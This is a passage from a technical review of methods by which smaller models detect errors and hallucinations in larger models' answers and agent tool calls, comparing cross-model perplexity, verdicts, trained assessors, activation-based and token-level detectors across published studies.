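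Answer agreement worked much better than cross-model perplexity on mathematics, but the verifier had to solve each problem. On MMLU, where an answer is a single token, writing an answer takes little more computation than reading one, and agreement worked as well as perplexity. Cross-model perplexity therefore saves the most computation on long answers, but it also works worst on them.

The high scores for agreement depend on a verifier that is usually right. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 24%. When the larger model checked the smaller one, agreement had an AUROC of 0.97. If the smaller model checked the larger one, it would disagree with at least 73% of the larger model's right answers, because it cannot solve most of the problems. Even if the smaller model disagreed with every wrong answer, the AUROC could not exceed 0.63.

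### When the reader is not the stronger model

A proxy is normally weaker than the model it checks, but in every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the verifier was at least as accurate as the generator. The closest they came to testing a weaker verifier was five pairs in which the two accuracies were within 3 points of each other.

| Test | Generator → verifier | Generator's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
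|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral 7B → OLMo-3 7B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Llama 1B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | Mistral 7B → Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | Qwen2.5-0.5B → Llama-3-8B | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | Mistral 7B → Llama-3-8B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The generator's own entropy beat cross-model perplexity in all five rows. In the third row, perplexity was worse than guessing, which Gorbett and Jana attribute to knowledge gaps that the two models share. But Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored even lower there (0.30), while its entropy did very well. The two measures normally rise and fall together when a model always picks its most likely token, so part of the failure may come from how the answers were formatted or split into tokens.

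Whether a larger capability gap helps depends on the task. On TriviaQA with a passage, the correlation between the gap and the AUROC of cross-model perplexity was 0.63, so more accurate verifiers tended to be better. On MMLU, excluding the two pairs with nearly equal accuracy, it was only 0.12, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that a verifier from a different model family can work well on such questions without being much more accurate. Including those two pairs raises the correlation to 0.32, which is still inconclusive with only 15 pairs.

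The verifier's own accuracy also seems to matter. In three MMLU pairs, the verifier answered only 42% or 43% of the questions correctly, and cross-model perplexity scored between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with an average of 0.78 in the 11 pairs with Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier. In two of the three pairs, the verifier was still much more accurate than the generator, Gemma 270M, whose 24% accuracy is no better than random choice among four options. A very small verifier may lack the knowledge needed to detect even a weak model's mistakes.

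Gorbett and Jana say they know of no earlier work that applies a second model's probabilities to a generated answer, but *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) had already described using an open model such as LLaMA to approximate the probabilities that a closed model does not expose. In two other early studies, some of the models that read the answers were weaker than the model that wrote them.

*ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) compared ways of detecting false statements in responses that came mostly from gpt-3.5-turbo. One method, GPTScore, adds a short instruction to the text and computes the text's perplexity with another model. They found that the instruction made little difference, so the method is close to cross-model perplexity. The reader was text-curie-001, an older and smaller OpenAI model. Perplexity did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52 on average over four datasets and 0.49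 on TriviaQA. An approximate entropy from the same reader reached 0.61 on TriviaQA. The models are old and GPT-4 supplied the TriviaQA labels, but this is the most direct test of a weak reader.

The same reader did much better on summaries by older models, where its perplexity correlated at 0.46 with human ratings of factual consistency. Friel and Sanyal found that many of the errors came from models that wrote nearly incoherent text. A better model assigns low probability to such text, but a larger model's errors are usually fluent.

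Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained small classifiers on four features of the probabilities that the reading model assigns to tokens. The first two are the lowest and the average probability of the tokens in the text. The third is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely token and that of the token in the text. The fourth is the smallest gap at any position between the probabilities of the most and least likely tokens. They trained the classifiers on labeled sentences from several models and tested them on sentences from another.

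GPT-2 Large achieved an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.62 when reading sentences from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, compared with 0.56 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-2 Large has fewer than a billion parameters, so a much smaller reader can be competitive if labels are available. But this area depends on the share of false sentences, so it does not show how far either reader was above chance. When Quevedo and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to judge simple true and false statements about cities, animals and similar subjects, its accuracy was between 43% and 54%, about what guessing would give.

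### Wording and length can cause false flags

A right answer can have a high perplexity because its wording is unusual. Suppose the proxy gives "1941" a probability of 0.80, "1942" a probability of 0.12 and "December" a probability of 0.01 as the first token of the answer. If the larger model writes "December 1941" and the proxy gives "1941" a probability of 0.98 after "December", the perplexity is 10.1. The wrong answer "1942" has a perplexity of 8.3, so the right answer looks more suspect.

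Gorbett and Jana recognize this problem and consider cross-model entropy less sensitive to it than cross-model perplexity. One of their pairs may be an example, since perplexity had an AUROC of 0.47 and entropy 0.84 when Qwen2.5-7B read OLMo-3 7B's trivia answers with a passage. A developer can also reduce the problem by asking the larger model for a short answer in a fixed format, such as a year alone, and giving that to the smaller model.

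Long answers also cause false flags if the developer multiplies the token probabilities without correcting for length. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports this problem for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the actions of AI agents (models that operate software tools). Harder tasks led to longer actions, and nearly all the multiplied scores were close to zero, which made them almost useless.

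Cross-model perplexity avoids this by averaging over tokens, but the average can hide a single wrong word. For example, if an answer has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.9 and one wrong token with a probability of 0.02, its perplexity is 1.34. A correct answer in which every token has a probability of 0.7 has a perplexity of 1.43, so perplexity would flag the correct answer first. The lowest token probability would reveal the wrong word, but longer answers have more chances to include an unlikely token.

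Length can also make a detector look much better than it is. Quevedo and colleagues tested BART, a small older model, on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a set of true and false ChatGPT answers. BART classified 95% of the answers correctly when it saw the question and 96% when it didn't. It was probably using some pattern in the answers themselves, as the researchers suspected.

Friel and Sanyal had already noticed that the false answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than the true ones. ChatGPT wrote the false answers under instructions to make things up, and they averaged 66 characters, compared with 14 for the true ones. About 90% of the true answers but only 5% of the false ones were shorter than 25 characters. On a set with equal numbers of true and false answers, a rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore be right about 92.5% of the time, without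 any language model. Anyone testing an answer-level signal should compare it with answer length alone.

### Scoring an agent's actions

An agent's action can be easier to check than a factual answer because the request often contains the information needed to judge it. A typical action is a *tool call*, which names a function and supplies values for its arguments, such as the order number for a refund. Zhao and colleagues had open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters read proposed tool calls and code from five unnamed agents, two of which were commercial models. The researchers graded the actions by running them or comparing them with reference answers, without using a language model as a judge.

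The reader, which they call a scorer, sees the conversation, the description of the available tools and the proposed action. It provides four kinds of signal:

- The *verdict* is P(True) for the action as a whole.
- *Teacher forcing* means giving a model existing text instead of letting it write its own. The score here is the average log-probability of the argument values.
- *Request-contrasted likelihood* is the log-probability of the argument values with the user's request in view, minus their log-probability when the request is withheld.
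- *Tool-choice competition* compares the chosen function with other available functions.

Contrasting the scorer's probabilities for a value with and without the user's request corrects for values that are common in general. Suppose a user asks for three tickets and the agent enters the usual default of one. The scorer might give "1" a probability of 0.30 with the request and 0.80 without it. An unusual but correct order number might have a probability of 0.25 with the request and 0.001 without it. Teacher forcing would rate the wrong ticket count as slightly more likely than the correct order number. The contrasted score is −0.98 for the ticket count and 5.5 for the order number, so it ranks the correct value higher.

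The best signal depends on the type of error. The table gives the AUROC for each signal with Qwen3-32B as the scorer, alongside the agent's stated confidence. BFCL and NESTFUL are sets of tool-use tasks, and AppWorld is a set of programming tasks in simulated apps. A dash marks a combination with no result.

| Test | Verdict | Teacher forcing | Request-contrasted | Tool choice | Agent's stated confidence |
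|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, whole programs | 0.89 | – | – | – | 0.79 |
| BFCL, short calls | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 | – | 0.64 |
| NESTFUL, nested calls | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | 0.62 |
| BFCL, required argument missing | 0.52 | 0.57 | – | – | 0.53 |
| BFCL, wrong function | 0.59 | – | – | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The verdict works best for judging whole programs but can miss a wrong value in an otherwise sensible call. On NESTFUL, its correlation with the accuracy of individual argument values was only 0.02, compared with 0.41 for teacher forcing.

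A developer often won't know which type of error to expect, so Zhao and colleagues suggest ranking the actions by each signal and averaging the ranks. In six tests, this combined score was never more than 0.02 below the best available signal, while the verdict or teacher forcing alone could be up to 0.18 below it. However, the most predictable call is sometimes the wrong one, which reverses the meaning of the teacher-forcing score. Although the scorer needs no training, the developer needs some graded examples from each kind of task to learn whether predictable calls are more likely to be right or wrong.

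Scorer size matters for some signals but not others. With teacher forcing, Qwen3-14B scored within 0.015 of Qwen3-32B in all six comparisons. The 32B model's verdict was significantly better than the 14B model's in six of nine comparisons, and its request-contrasted likelihood was 0.04 to 0.05 better in both comparisons. These tests did not include scorers with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the result for teacher forcing may not extend to a model that runs on a laptop.

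The gain over the agent's stated confidence was usually modest. The verdict was better by an average of 0.02 across five datasets. On xLAM, a set of single tool calls, request-contrasted likelihood was better by 0.07 to 0.28 for the three agents outside the main commercial family. On difficult programming problems, the verdict scored a widely quoted 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence. However, the verdict came from a large open model judging 139 solutions, so the result is not evidence that a small proxy would work. On database queries, the large scorer reached 0.73, the agent's stated confidence 0.72, and Qwen3-32B 0.69.

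Asking the agent for the same action several times was a poor alternative for the two commercial agents, because 94% to 96% of their repeated calls were identical. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, while request-contrasted likelihood scored 0.14 and 0.19 higher. For two other agents, whose repeated calls varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the scorer had no clear advantage.

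These results are some of the best evidence that a smaller model can usefully check a larger one, since the commercial agents were frontier models. But Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the scorers would perform the tasks themselves, so the capability gap is uncertain. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, by contrast, reports that every method based on a second model's token probabilities was poor at separating successes from failures. One possible reason is that it used scores for individual actions to judge a whole task, and a task can fail even if the scored action was correct.

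### When a yes-or-no verdict is useful

The verdict was close to guessing in Gorbett and Jana's tests on factual questions but was often the best signal in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Model size probably explains part of the difference. The verifiers in the factual tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and the verdict quickly becomes less reliable as models get smaller. On BFCL's basic tasks, its AUROC was 0.62 for Qwen3-32B and 0.54 for Qwen3-14B when each had to choose between "yes" and "no".

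Tasks also differ in how much information they give the reader. A reader can compare a refund call with the customer's request, but nothing in the question about PGGB would help it check an invented expansion. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the text provided, excluding cases that depend on an outside fact. Mathematics falls in between because the working is visible but the reader has to follow it. Across the factual and mathematical tests, P(True) had its highest average, 0.60, in mathematics.

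How the developer obtains the verdict also matters. On the same basic BFCL tasks, Qwen3-32B's verdict reached 0.73 when the researchers took the probability from the token it generated freely instead of forcing it to choose. Gorbett and Jana report that P(True) on mathematics averaged 0.46 across eight pairs in a separate run, but 0.63 across the same pairs in their main results. They do not explain the difference, but it suggests that small changes in setup can make a weak signal useless.

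Letting the model reading the answer reason before it gives a verdict can help. Friel and Sanyal gave gpt-3.5-turbo detailed instructions to explain whether a response contained a false or unsupported claim, then answer yes or no. They repeated this five times and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. The score's average AUROC was 0.78. On DROP, a set of questions that require combining several facts from a passage, the AUROC was 0.79 with the detailed instructions and 0.54 with an ordinary request to reason step by step.

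But gpt-3.5-turbo had also written most of the responses it judged, so it was mostly checking its own work rather than a larger model's. Generating five written explanations also takes far more compute than a single pass. For a proxy with 8 billion parameters or fewer that checks short factual answers, cross-model perplexity or entropy is a better first choice than an immediate verdict, although neither is well tested when the model reading the answer is weaker than the one that wrote it.

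### Acting on the score

A developer can use the score to decide which actions need human review. Zhao and colleagues simulated this by accepting only the highest-scoring half of the actions. On one set of BFCL tasks, accuracy rose from 69% for all actions to 74% for the accepted half, and on xLAM it rose from 37% to 52%. Almost half of the accepted actions on xLAM were still wrong.

The researchers also inserted one error into each sequence of calls and allowed one review per sequence. Reviewing the least trusted call led to a repair in 92% of the xLAM sequences, compared with 42% when reviewing a random call. The figures were 65% and 40% on NESTFUL. Artificial errors may be easier to find than an agent's own mistakes, so these figures probably overstate what a reviewer would gain in practice.

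The 14B scorer took 0.12 to 0.16 seconds to score a typical call with about 1,500 tokens of context. It can run while the tool is working if the action is easy to undo, but a developer who wants to be able to block a refund has to wait for the score before running the tool.

In the other approach, the agent receives the score along with the result of each action and decides what to do next. Zhao and colleagues tried this on 193 NL2BASH tasks, which involve writing commands for the command line, and on 417 AppWorld tasks. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed.

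| Information added to each result | NL2BASH | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9% | 59.5% |
| A notice that an audit is under way | 38.9% | – |
| A random number presented as the score | 44.0% | 72.7% |
| Verdict | 43.0% | – |
| Request-contrasted likelihood | 47.2% | – |
| Teacher forcing | 49.7% | – |
| Combined score | 51.8% | 73.1% |

Showing the agent the combined score raised its success rate by about 12 points on NL2BASH and 14 points on AppWorld. On AppWorld, a random number helped almost as much, so the agent gained mostly from seeing a number rather than from the information in it. On NL2BASH, the combined score was significantly better than a random number.

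The likely reason is that AppWorld's programs usually produce an error message when they fail, so the agent already has evidence that something is wrong. A faulty NL2BASH command often returns a plausible result. In a set of published example runs, half of the wrong steps gave no error message. A score is most useful for errors of this kind. Wrong factual answers also come without an error message, so a score might help there too, but an experiment to test this would need the same random-number control.

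The method fails on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, because most failures there are omissions. If an agent never issues a refund it should have issued, the scorer has no call to read. The benchmark also has no answer key for individual calls. Scores for whole conversations were still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.68, but they could not show which action was missing.

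## Training a small detector on the larger model's past answers

A proxy can produce all the signals described so far without having seen any of the larger model's mistakes. A developer who has kept the larger model's past answers can also train a small detector on them.

### Preparing the data

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put questions like those expected in use to the larger model, and save each answer with the model version and the prompt.
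2. Mark each answer right or wrong, using an answer key, human graders or a judge model.
3. Divide the questions into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set.
4. Train a small model or a simple classifier to predict the marks, either from the question alone or from the question and the answer.

The detector learns any mistakes in the correctness labels it is trained on. If a judge model shares some of the larger model's errors and labels them correct, the detector learns to classify similar answers as reliable.

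All answers to the same question have to go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the detector can score well by memorizing which questions are hard, without learning to recognize errors. A random split also tests the detector only on material similar to its training data, so the developer should also test it separately on topics absent from the training set and on answers from a later version of the larger model.

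### Predicting failure from the question

An assessor that sees only the question can run before the larger model does. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built what they believe was the first assessor for language models. The task was data wrangling, converting entries such as dates, phone numbers and names into a standard format. They used results from 26 models of up to 175 billion parameters, four of them GPT-3 models and 22 from Google.

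Their assessor was a *random forest*, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees into one prediction. It used 54 yes-or-no features of each entry, such as whether the entry starts with a digit or contains a dot. It also used the number of worked examples in the prompt and facts about the larger model, such as its parameter count. All results for the same entry stayed in the same data split. The table compares the assessor's AUROC with that of GPT-3's own confidence, the probability GPT-3 gave to its answer.

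| Larger model | Accuracy | Assessor | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada, 350M | 52% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3 Babbage, 1.3B | 58% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3 Curie, 6.7B | 63% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, 175B | 69% | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The assessor predicted GPT-3's errors almost as well as GPT-3's own confidence did, without running GPT-3. But these scores are easier to reach than they look, because each row combines prompts with zero to ten worked examples. In earlier tests of data wrangling, Davinci was right 56% of the time with one example and almost 90% with ten. If half of the prompts had one example and half had ten, a rule that flagged every one-example prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.72 without using the entry itself.

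### A hundred questions for each new model

An assessor trained for one model goes out of date when the provider retires that model. To avoid grading thousands of answers from each replacement, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, trained a *generic assessor* on the results of many earlier models. To assess a new model, it needs only that model's results on a small set of reference questions.

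The assessor receives a list showing which reference questions the model answered correctly, along with a description of the new question, usually its similarity to each reference question. The similarity measure uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The assessor can learn to predict failure when the model got the most similar reference questions wrong.

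One test used 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets. The researchers trained the generic assessor on results from OpenAI models up to GPT-3.5 and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. For comparison, they also trained a specific assessor for each GPT-4 version, which took 26,270 graded answers from that version, while the generic assessor needed 100 from each.

The specific assessors were always better on new questions from the same datasets, but usually not by much. Reference questions chosen at random worked about as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods. Results were similar in a second collection, where the new models were Claude and Llama models.

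Both kinds of assessor did worse on types of reasoning that were missing from the training set. Even the specific assessors performed poorly on some types, although each had more than 22,000 graded answers from the model it assessed. On several types, the generic assessor did worse than a simpler one that used either none of the new model's results or only those results. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues also found lower scores on unfamiliar questions in *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors.

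### Rating what a question demands

Embeddings mostly capture what a question is about, which may be why they help less on new topics. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a question by what it demands. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. In a classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

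The researchers rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and trained random forests to predict from the ratings whether each of 15 models would succeed. They compared the random forests with assessors based on embeddings and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict success from the question's text. They report that the random forests made better predictions, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. The ratings also help explain a prediction, since a model with an ability of 2 on some scale will probably fail a question that demands 4.

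The random forest is far smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model, but a language model still has to rate every new question on every scale. That could take more compute than running the 8B assessor.

### Imitating the larger model

The next design also reads the answer, and it can learn from ungraded past answers. In *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a proxy to write like the larger model, then use it to score the larger model's answers.

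The larger model answers each of about 100 prompts 15 times, once with almost no randomness and 14 times with more. For each prompt, the researchers keep the low-randomness answer and the nine others most similar to it, which gives 1,000 examples of the larger model's typical answers. They then train a smaller proxy model, Llama 3 3B in most tests, to reproduce these examples.

The training is *adversarial* because it sets two models against each other. A second small model, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish the larger model's answers from the proxy's imitations, while the proxy learns to make imitations that the discriminator accepts as real. The proxy's training minimizes

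$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is low when the proxy assigns high probability to the tokens in the larger model's answers. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is low when the discriminator classifies the proxy's imitations as the larger model's answers. Training updates the discriminator twice for each update of the proxy, and stops when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two models' answers.

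To score a new answer, the trained proxy reads it once, as in cross-model perplexity. However, the score uses the proxy's raw scores for the tokens instead of its probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with raw scores of 12 and 8 at one position and 6 and 2 at another. The probabilities are 98% and 2% in both cases, because they depend only on the difference between the raw scores. Cui and colleagues treat higher raw scores as a sign of more knowledge and calculate

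$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k + 1)}$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens considered and $\alpha_k$ is the raw score of token $k$, with negative scores set to zero. This gives 0.09 at the first position and 0.20 at the second, so the proxy counts as less knowledgeable at the second. They multiply this value by a measure of how evenly the raw scores are spread across the tokens, then average the result over the most uncertain fifth of the answer. Using only that fifth makes it harder for a single wrong word to disappear in the average.

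A proxy trained to imitate the larger model can miss that model's confident errors because it learns to copy them. If the larger model repeats the same misconception in all 15 answers, the proxy can expose it only if the imitation is imperfect or the proxy keeps some knowledge of its own.

The results suggest that most of the signal was present before the imitation training. The table shows the AUROC on TruthfulQA for Llama 3 3B with the same scoring method.

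| Larger model | Proxy before training | Proxy after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 0.75 |

These small gains may be slightly too high. Half of the training prompts came from the dataset used for testing. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so a test on 800 of them almost certainly includes some of the roughly 50 used in training, although the proxy's training data did not show which answers were right.

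The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 18.2% in AUROC over the strongest competing method for GPT-4. The mean AUROC over three question sets was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the best method that samples several answers from GPT-4. The paper also reports a 6.7% improvement over a method that uses Llama 2 70B's own raw scores, but this is a difference in percentage points (71.9 against 65.2).

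The claim that a proxy with 1% of the larger model's parameters is enough also needs qualification. A 3-billion-parameter proxy would be 1% of GPT-4's size only if GPT-4 had 300 billion parameters, and OpenAI has not published its size. The same proxy is about 4% of the size of Llama 2 70B and 9% of the size of Qwen3-32B. The best evidence for the claim is a separate test in which Llama 3 1B, at 1.4% of Llama 2 70B's size, scored 0.78 on TruthfulQA after training, no better than the untrained 3B proxy.

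### Reading the proxy's activations

A detector can also use the proxy's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that a small model's activations can contain good information about an answer's quality even when the model's written output is poor. A developer needs labeled examples to extract that information.

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) tested this with seven open models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read a source document, a question and an answer, and a classifier learned to predict whether the answer contradicted the document or went beyond it. The method checks an answer against a source document, so it would not help with the PGGB question unless the user had a document that explained the term.

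The researchers computed 18 kinds of signal from each reading. Many describe *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token affects how the model processes the current one. A model has many *attention heads*, each with its own weights. If few heads give much weight to the document while the model reads the answer, the answer may not come from the document. Other signals include perplexity, the answer's length relative to the document, and the number of words the two share.

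The training data contained 72,135 examples from five datasets. The researchers trained one classifier on a mix of all five and another only on RAGTruth, a set of responses that six models, including GPT-4, wrote from documents. The table shows both classifiers' AUROC on RAGTruth for some of the readers.

| Reader | Trained on the mix | Trained on RAGTruth only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.83 |
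| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The seven readers' best scores on RAGTruth differ by only 2.3 percentage points, although the largest reader is 18 times the size of the smallest. Singh and colleagues conclude that a small reader is nearly as good as a large one. This may be true, but the scores could also be close because the readers share some inputs that have little to do with their activations: the relative length, the word overlap and the score of a separate hallucination detector made by Vectara.

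The researchers point out that attention signals account for more than 88% of the importance in their random forests. But attention signals also make up between 85% and 96% of the inputs, because each head in each layer counts as a separate input. So the average attention input is no more important than the average input of any other kind. A classifier trained only on the shared inputs would show how much the readers add.

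The mix of datasets may also train the classifier to rely on superficial cues. RAGTruth supplies only about a fifth of the examples, and most of the others are artificial. Every reader reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on HaluEval, where answer length alone separates most of the false answers from the true ones. If the datasets also contain different shares of false answers, the classifier can improve its score by recognizing which dataset an example comes from.

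The results on RAGTruth fit this explanation. Every reader did worse on RAGTruth when trained on the mix, even though the mix added about 40,000 training examples to RAGTruth's 10,563. On a collection of fact-checking datasets held out of training, the classifiers averaged 67% to 70% accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, compared with 75% for a dedicated fact-checking model. Six to nine of the signals reversed their meaning on this collection. For example, its documents are longer, so even a faithful answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with the document.

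The paper also reports separate results for each of the six models that wrote the RAGTruth responses, including an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4. These per-model results are unreliable because the researchers used artificial groups of 377 responses; the processed data did not record which model wrote each one. The overall scores include GPT-4's responses but do not measure how well a small reader detects GPT-4's errors specifically.

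### Marking the wrong tokens

In a long solution, it helps to know where the mistake is. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenHD, a detector made by training small Qwen3 models to give each token a probability of being part of an error. TokenHD reads a solution once and writes no explanation.

Marking individual tokens in tens of thousands of solutions by hand would take a long time, so the researchers used four language models as critics. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and each critic quoted the passages it considered wrong. Only 64% of the quotations matched the solution exactly, so another model corrected them, which raised the share to 98%. The researchers then combined the critics' marks, giving more weight to critics that agreed better with stronger models on a small sample. This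 produced about 49,000 solutions for training, although adding data beyond half that number helped little.

The table gives results on Math-500, a set of competition problems. F1, measured on wrong solutions, combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if the detector marks exactly the right tokens. The last column gives the share of tokens in correct solutions that the detector left unmarked.

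| Detector | F1, wrong solutions | Unmarked, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD 0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD 8B | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9% |

The smallest TokenHD model located errors better than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with more than 50 times as many parameters that was also one of the four critics. However, it raised many more false alarms: in a correct 400-token solution, it would mark about 21 tokens on average, compared with about one for QwQ-32B. Increasing the detector's size to 8B greatly reduced false alarms but barely changed F1.

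The test also leaves out some of the hardest errors, those that neither GPT-5 nor o3 could find. These two models supplied the reference marks, and a wrong solution counted only if those marks identified an error. The researchers also removed wrong solutions from the training data if the critics found no errors in them.

TokenHD 8B's AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 measures how well it separates wrong tokens from right ones within solutions already known to contain errors. To flag whole answers, a developer would have to combine the token scores, for example by taking the highest, and test the combined score on a mix of right and wrong answers.

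### Learning topics instead of errors

A trained detector may learn which topics the larger model finds hard without learning anything about individual answers. Suppose the larger model answers 500 questions about capital cities and 500 about chemical constants:

| Topic | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 475 | 25 |
| Chemical constants | 325 | 175 |

A detector that flags every answer about chemistry catches 175 of the 200 errors but also flags 325 of the 800 right answers. Its AUROC is 0.73, about the same as the average that Cui and colleagues report for GPT-4. Yet it cannot distinguish right answers about chemistry from wrong ones, so its AUROC falls to 0.5 if all future questions are about chemistry.

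Knowing that the larger model is weak in chemistry is still useful, but a table of past error rates by topic would provide the same warning without a trained model. A developer can use several controls to find out whether a detector does more than this:

- Compare it with a rule that uses only each topic's past error rate.
- Calculate the AUROC separately within each topic. The chemistry rule above would score 0.5 in both.
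- Test it on topics that were not in the training set.
- Train one version on the question alone and another on the answer alone. If the answer alone is enough, as it was for BART on HaluEval, the detector may be using length or style.
- Ask the larger model the same question several times, keep the questions with both right and wrong answers, and measure how often the detector ranks the wrong answer as more suspect.

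The last and strictest control tests whether the detector can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. A detector can pass a test on new topics by learning that questions with rare names or exact figures are hard in any topic, but that doesn't help it here. An assessor that is given only the question scores both answers the same, so its AUROC on this test is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC on a mixed set of questions is therefore not evidence that it recognizes wrong answers.

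TokenHD's scores for locating errors are harder to explain by topic, since all the tokens in a solution belong to the same problem. The detector's performance still depends on which topics it was trained on. A version of TokenHD 8B trained only on mathematics had an F1 of 49 on programming problems, and adding programming examples to the training data raised it to 74.

### When the larger model changes

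A detector trained on an old model's errors will raise false alarms about questions that a new model can answer. Suppose the old model got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the new model corrects 120 of those errors but makes 20 new ones. A detector that had learned the old errors perfectly would still flag 200 answers, of which only 80 would be wrong, and would miss the 20 new errors.

A detector that reads the answer may adapt better to a new model, because it can respond to what that model wrote. TokenHD, trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, also worked well on those of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. But on solutions from Gemini 2.0 Flash, its F1 on Math-500 fell from 65 to 41, and adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised it only to 42.

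Unfamiliar style is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to detect, or they may take up less of each solution, which lowers F1 even if the detector ranks tokens equally well. If the mistakes are harder to detect, retraining on the new model's answers may not restore the detector's performance.

The designs also differ in how much work an update requires.

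| Design | Work needed for a new larger model |
|---|---|
| Assessor for one model | Grade thousands of new answers and retrain |
| Generic assessor | Grade about 100 answers |
| Imitation | Collect about 1,500 ungraded answers and retrain |
| Activation reader | Test on graded answers, and retrain if the score falls |
| Token-level detector | Test on marked solutions, and retrain if the score falls |

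Min and colleagues tried to avoid full retraining by merging the weights of separate detectors for mathematics and programming. The merged detectors located errors in code nearly as well as one trained on both kinds of data, but their F1 on mathematics fell from 65 to between 41 and 50. Retraining on the combined data was slower but did not cause this drop.

A provider may also change a model without changing its name. The developer can detect this by asking the model the same reference questions at regular intervals and comparing its answers with earlier ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that some randomness remains even with the sampling temperature set to zero, so a few differences are not enough to show that the model has changed. Asking the questions several times before relying on the detector shows how much the answers normally vary.

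## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, but a user has to either accept the answer or check it. The developer therefore has to choose a threshold above which answers are flagged, then measure how many wrong answers the detector misses and how many correct ones it flags. Each step requires a separate set of the larger model's answers that have been graded for correctness.

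### Building the question set

The test questions should cover the same topics as those the larger model will receive in use, with a similar mix of easy and hard ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) ranked uncertainty measures on four datasets and three models. The rankings changed more between datasets than between models, so a detector that works well on trivia may not on summaries.

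The developer collects and grades answers in the same way as for training a detector, then chooses the threshold on the validation set. The developer should not use the test set until every choice is final.

### When the grades are wrong

The easiest way to grade an answer is to check whether it exactly matches a reference answer, but this rejects many right answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people grade 141 short answers from two models. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 right answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any response that contains the reference answer, rejected 19 right answers and accepted 2 wrong ones.

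Random grading errors make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose the larger model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the grader randomly marks 90 of those wrong. Almost half of the 190 answers marked wrong are then actually right. Even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.76 against these grades, because it would rank the 90 misgraded answers as no more likely to be wrong than the other right ones.

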